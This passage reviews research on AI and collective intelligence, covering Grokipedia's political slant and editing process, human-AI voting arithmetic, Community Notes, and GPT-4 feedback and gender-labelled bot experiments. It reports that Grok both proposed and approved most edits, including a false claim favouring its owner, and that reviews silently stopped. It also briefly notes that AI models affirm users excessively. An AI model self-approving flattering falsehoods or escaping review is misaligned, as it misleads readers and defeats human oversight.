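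These numbers are small for a site that launched with about 885,000 articles, and they rely on Wikipedia's own blacklist, which conservative critics say is biased. The Dublin study doesn't depend on that list, so the two studies support each other more strongly than if they had used the same method. Neither study examined what the articles say about their subjects.

Vlahos and colleagues had four LLMs rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The LLMs rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, mostly in the subject's favour, and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians of the economic right, and Wikipedia to favour social liberals. All four models rated Grokipedia less neutral, including Grok, whose ratings showed the smallest gap. The models disagreed widely about the level of bias (Claude rated 25% of articles neutral,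 DeepSeek 86.9%), so the comparison between the two sites is more reliable than the percentages.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, give reason to doubt that "rightward" is accurate. They used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to estimate from each sentence whether its author supports conservatives or liberals. Wikipedia states that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia introduces the same fact with the words "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's estimate that the author sympathises with conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

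In February 2026, 89% of Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Democratic ones barely moved on average. The researchers then compared the shift with each politician's voting record in Congress, on a scale that runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). Using their data from November, they found that

shift ≈ 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score.

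This gives a shift of about 0.18 to the right for a conservative at +0.5 and about 0.05 to the left for a liberal at −0.5. The shift is zero at around −0.3. Koch and Posztos think Grok may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. A test found no clear extra shift for Republicans whose races Musk's political fund had spent money on, but it could rule out only a fairly large one. The classifier also can't always distinguish text that takes a side from text that describes one.

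This result does not fit easily with Yasseri's general view that LLMs smooth over differences and favour the majority view. Grok seems to have made politicians' biographies less alike across the encyclopedia. But a reader of a single biography may well get one side's account, told fluently and with no sign that anyone objects, which is close to what Yasseri fears.

### Grokipedia since the snapshot

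Yasseri and Mohammadi used a snapshot of Grokipedia from November 2025, and the site has changed a lot since then. By August 2026 it had over 6 million articles. The average article on politicians in Vlahos and colleagues' sample shrank from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2, so findings about length go out of date quickly.

How Grokipedia handles corrections is a better test of Yasseri's argument about openness. Readers can't edit an article, but they can suggest a change, and Grok decides whether to accept it. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 225,496 suggestions and found that Grok's own accounts had made 57.8% of them, so the same system was often both proposing and approving changes. Wikipedia's bots needed the community's permission before they could start. In one example of the danger,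 reported by the Columbia Journalism Review, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry at the end of January 2026 that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, a day after files that mentioned him were released. The statement was false, although a mention is not evidence of wrongdoing.

At first, Grok answered a typical suggestion in about three minutes and accepted about three quarters of factual corrections. On 14 March 2026, Grok apparently rewrote much of the site. The rewrite broke the links between old suggestions and the text they referred to, and the public log began to show many accepted edits as rejected, even where the change was still in the article. Reviews stopped on 24 April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including one to add that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had gone public. The Next Web's *Elon Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*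 reported that xAI had made no announcement and had not answered questions from The Verge.

This episode supports Yasseri more directly than the source-bias shift does. Grokipedia was not completely closed, because it had a public record of its decisions, but the record was unreliable and the owner could stop the process without telling anyone. According to Adair, updates resumed in late September. Koch and Posztos collected their second set of biographies on 8 November and write that the site has not reviewed edits since April, but their source for this is the August article. Their measurements suggest that the rewrite changed little politically. The average shift for the same Republicans was 0.126 in February and 0.125 in November.

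Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, also checked the accuracy of the articles about himself, a kind of test the Dublin study left out. Wikipedia's article had about 700 words and no errors, while Grokipedia's had 5,600 words and 32 errors. A second Grokipedia article merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. One biography can't represent 6 million articles, and Adair credited Grok with finding details and context that Wikipedia lacked. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI for that kind of search, which is close to the division of labour Yasseri proposed in 2025.

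Mistakes like these can reach people who never visit the site. In a March 2026 analysis cited by DiResta and Robertson, the marketing software company Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia and about 25 million of Wikipedia in answers from ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and other AI systems.

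## How AI changes the way people deliberate and cooperate

Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, reviewed research on groups that include both people and AI systems. They propose describing such a group as a network whose members connect in three layers. The cognition layer holds mental processes such as remembering and deciding, which researchers can observe only indirectly. The information layer consists of the messages and data that members exchange, and the physical layer consists of their tangible actions.

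A change in one layer can spread to the others. In the flash crash, a large sell order (physical layer) showed up in the market's data streams (information layer), and trading algorithms reacted to the data (cognition layer) by selling more. Another example is citizen science, where volunteers help researchers with tasks such as sorting images of galaxies. An AI classifier speeds up the sorting, but volunteers may lose their motivation and leave. If they all left, the authors expect the AI's performance would eventually decline.

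Cui and Yasseri expect a group of people and AI to do better than people alone when its members bring different knowledge, communicate well and know when to overrule the AI. They expect it to do worse when people rely on wrong advice or when members think too differently to coordinate well. In some studies, people who saw an AI's reasons accepted its advice more often whether or not it was right, but in another, explanations reduced over-reliance.

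Much of this evidence comes from all-human teams, and the paper leaves open what ratio of people to AI works best. Its layers are a useful checklist of what to examine, but they can't be used to predict whether a particular team will benefit.

### One adviser for a whole team

Yasseri told Armstrong that one risk of AI in social systems is "reduced diversity of thought". A simple calculation shows how this can happen even when the AI is better than the people it advises.

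Suppose nine people answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, which makes the majority right 73.3% of the time. The team then adds an AI adviser that is right 70% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. Each member copies its answer with probability r and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Individual accuracy becomes 0.6 + 0.1r, so it rises with every increase in copying. The majority's accuracy is

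0.7 × M(0.6 + 0.4r) + 0.3 × M(0.6 − 0.6r),

where M(p) is the chance that at least five of nine people are right when each is right with probability p.

| How often members copy the adviser | Individual accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 73.3% |
| A quarter of the time | 62.5% | 74.4% |
| Half the time | 65% | 71.6% |
| Always | 70% | 70% |

A little copying helps, because the adviser adds information. With more copying, members increasingly make the same mistakes, and the vote no longer cancels them out. A much better adviser changes the result. A team that always copied an adviser that was right 90% of the time would also be right 90% of the time, though nobody would disagree when it was wrong. Members can avoid part of the problem by writing down their own answers before they see the advice.

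LLMs that join a group as members can also have something in common from the start. In an independent study, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and LLM agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. Each round, they paired participants at random and showed them their partner's description with a similarity score. They measured agreement by how similar the final descriptions were across the group.

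Agreement rose by 8% when agents made up an eighth of the group, fell by 23% when they made up a third, and recovered when they made up three quarters. The agents' descriptions were similar before anyone had interacted, and the agents changed theirs less than people did. People and agents settled on images such as a sitting rabbit in groups with few agents. They listed triangles and squares in groups with many agents, where the share of descriptions that used a real-world comparison fell from 80% to 5%.

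This supports Yasseri's point that strong agreement can hide a loss of variety. But the game used a single shape and had no right answer, so it can't show whether the groups became less intelligent. The result also depended on the model. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker LLM for a third of the group, agreement was about as high as in the groups with few agents.

### How Community Notes works and what its authors cite

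Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts, requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021. New contributors start by rating other people's notes and may write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the notes' final outcomes. An algorithm places contributors on a spectrum of opinion based on their past ratings. X displays a note under a post only if enough contributors from different parts of the spectrum rate it helpful.

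By June 2026, 1,408,000 users had written or rated at least one note, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). But most notes never appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a study that Yasseri led, analysed the 1.6 million notes in the public archive for the first four years. Only 8.3% reached "helpful" status, and 87.7% still needed more ratings. Of the posts with at least one proposed note, 13.55% got a helpful one, after an average delay of 26 hours.

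The team also extracted the links from English-language notes, about 80% of which had at least one. X itself was the most cited site, followed by Wikipedia and YouTube. An antivirus site for cryptocurrency users ranked fourth because one very active and probably automated account linked to it repeatedly. A count of links is therefore a poor guide to what most contributors trust. A link to X may also just point to an earlier post that contradicts the one under discussion.

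Yasseri has cited the finding to criticize Musk, who attacks Wikipedia's sources while his own platform, X, relies on them. The ranking supports that criticism. Yasseri also wrote that note authors use "the same list of approved sources as Wikipedia", but according to the study, X asks contributors to judge for themselves whether most people would trust a source.

How far the sources lean left depends on the method. Mohammadi and colleagues classified the 30 most cited sites and found that most were neutral and several leaned left. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) used a different rating service and found that about 52% of notes had a left-leaning bias and 13.61% had a right-leaning bias, but the service had rated only half of the links.

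### An AI that argues with note writers

In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) tested whether an LLM could improve notes on social media posts before anyone rates them. They recruited 893 Americans, 455 Democrats and 438 Republicans, through Prolific, a paid research platform. Each participant saw one of 40 political posts from X, half pro-Democrat and half pro-Republican, judged whether it was misleading, and wrote a note of up to 280 characters.

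GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, then argued against the note, supported it with further arguments, or rephrased it neutrally without adding anything. Participants had seven minutes to revise their notes using this feedback. The researchers told about half of them that a human expert had written it, but this made no significant difference to how much of the feedback they used.

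A separate group of 1,354 Democrats and Republicans scored the original and revised notes for helpfulness from 0 to 10. The researchers adjusted for how generous each rater was and classed each revision as better, unchanged or worse. They also calculated a "feedback acceptance rate", which measures how similar the final note was to the feedback.

The table gives their regression results as odds ratios. The first two columns of numbers compare everyone who received each kind of feedback with those who received neutral feedback, and a number below 1 means a worse result. The last two show the factor by which the odds of a better result change when acceptance rises by 0.1, about one standard deviation.

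| Feedback | Overall, Democratic raters | Overall, Republican raters | Per 0.1 acceptance, Democratic raters | Per 0.1 acceptance, Republican raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| Supporting | 1.08 | 0.76 | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Arguing | 0.53 | 0.72 | 1.45 | 1.46 |

In their abstract, Mohammadi and Yasseri report "the most substantial gains coming from argumentative feedback". That describes the last two columns, where notes closer to the arguing feedback were more likely to improve. But overall, arguing feedback did significantly worse than a neutral rephrasing with both groups of raters, and participants used less of it. A platform that gave every note writer an arguing chatbot should expect the overall result, since it can't choose only the people who will take the advice.

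Even among people who used the feedback, the advantage of arguing feedback over neutral feedback is uncertain. The difference between their figures in the last two columns is not statistically significant. In the model's estimates, arguing feedback at equal acceptance never does better than neutral feedback with Democratic raters, and does better with Republican raters only when acceptance exceeds about 0.85. The researchers randomly assigned the feedback but not how much of it writers accepted, so more careful writers may have both accepted more feedback and written better notes.

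The acceptance rate is also an odd way to measure engagement with a counterargument. Someone who copies GPT-4's phrasing gets a high score, while someone who thinks hard about an objection but answers it in their own words may get a low one. In the paper's example of a successful revision, the participant kept their original position and borrowed some of the wording. Raters may have liked the better prose as much as the better reasoning.

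The experiment took place in a single session away from X, so it did not measure lasting change or use on a live platform. It also did not test factual accuracy, as the authors acknowledge. No group revised without feedback, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4's feedback helped more than rereading alone would have.

There are still good reasons to study chatbots that disagree. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that AI models affirm users much more often than people do. They also cite an experiment by Lai and colleagues (2025) in which a politically biased AI helped people judge headlines when it exposed them to opposing views, although they trusted it less. These findings and the low acceptance of feedback that argued suggest that the chatbots people enjoy using may not be the ones that most improve their judgement.

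### Would discussion improve Community Notes?

Yasseri wants Community Notes to let contributors discuss a note, as Wikipedia's editors do on talk pages, instead of only rating it. In October 2025, he wrote that his research had shown that this kind of deliberation improves "accuracy and trust among participants", even between people and AI. The feedback experiment measured helpfulness, not accuracy or trust, so it doesn't support this claim. It also involved little deliberation, because GPT-4 commented once and participants couldn't question it. The researchers removed 28 cases in which people had replied to the feedback, with "I agree" for example, instead of revising their notes.

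Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), with Yasseri as senior author, describe a better test in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*. In their 2023 experiment, 432 Democrats and Republicans wrote notes alone, then chatted in pairs to agree on a joint version. Three PhD students from outside the US, acting as experts, rated the individual notes 2.9 out of 10 for helpfulness on average and the joint notes 3.4, about 17% higher. Ordinary raters saw a smaller gain, which was statistically significant only among Republicans.

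Everyone wrote alone first, so some of the gain may have come from a second try. But the researchers also randomly decided whether partners could see each other's party, and this comparison avoids that problem. The experts' scores rose by 0.76 points when party was hidden and by 0.16 when it was visible. Mixed pairs improved notes on Republican posts more than Republican pairs did (0.78 points versus 0.11), but mixing parties made no significant difference for Democratic posts.

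These results give some support for discussion, but not necessarily for the kind on Wikipedia, where talk pages are public and regular editors come to know each other's views. Juncosa and colleagues recommend exposing contributors to different opinions while hiding their political identities. X already gives contributors aliases, but others can still guess a contributor's politics from earlier notes.

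Discussion could also make the delays worse. Mohammadi and Yasseri acknowledge that two people with opposing views would have to be available at the same time, which is one reason they tried an AI instead. Most notes fail because they don't get enough ratings from both sides, and neither experiment tested whether a discussed note would get those ratings sooner. Meanwhile, X lets top contributors use AI to propose notes, so the AI does the drafting that the experiment left to people.

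### Partners with a gender

Cooperation can also depend on what people believe about a machine before it does anything. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In this version, players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 100.

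The 402 participants, all from the UK, played ten single rounds, each with a new partner. In eight rounds, a label identified the partner as a human or an AI bot and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. Participants also predicted what each partner would do, which let the researchers separate people who defected because they expected the partner to defect from those who expected cooperation and took advantage of it.

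The researchers' software, not an LLM or a person, picked every partner's move at random, so any difference came from the labels.

Participants cooperated with supposed humans 52% of the time and with supposed bots 49%, which is not a significant difference. Their motives for defecting differed more. Of those who defected against a supposed bot, 40.6% were exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate, compared with 29.5% of those who defected against a supposed human. Such exploitation made up about 21% of all choices with supposed bots and 14% with supposed humans.

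Gender had a larger effect on cooperation:

| Partner's gender label | Cooperation with "humans" | Cooperation with "bots" |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

People cooperated most with female partners, but those who defected against female partners were also the most likely to be exploiting them, especially when the partner was an AI. With male partners, defectors mostly expected the partner to defect too. According to the abstract, participants distrusted male AI more than male humans, but in the results section this distrust was most common towards male humans.

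Bazazi and colleagues conclude that giving an AI a gender can make people more willing to cooperate with it, because earlier experiments with genderless AI found less cooperation. But this comparison is between different studies with different participants. In their own experiment, people cooperated with genderless bots about as much as with bots on average. The evidence is stronger for the finding that gender stereotypes extend to machines.

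This probably carries over to LLMs that have a gendered name or voice, at least at the start of a conversation. It is less clear how long it would last, because a chatbot explains itself and responds to what people say, and that behaviour could outweigh the label.

A later experiment on groups points in that direction. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) grouped three people with a simple programmed bot, which they labelled as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and shared it equally among the four players. Each contributed token therefore returned 0.375 tokens to every player, so contributing raised the group's total earnings but reduced the contributor's own.

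The researchers had predicted that people would cooperate less with an AI in the group. Instead, the 236 participants responded mainly to what the group had contributed in the previous round, and any effect of the AI label was smaller than five tokens. However, players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label might matter again if players could see the bot's choices, as people can when they talk to a chatbot directly.
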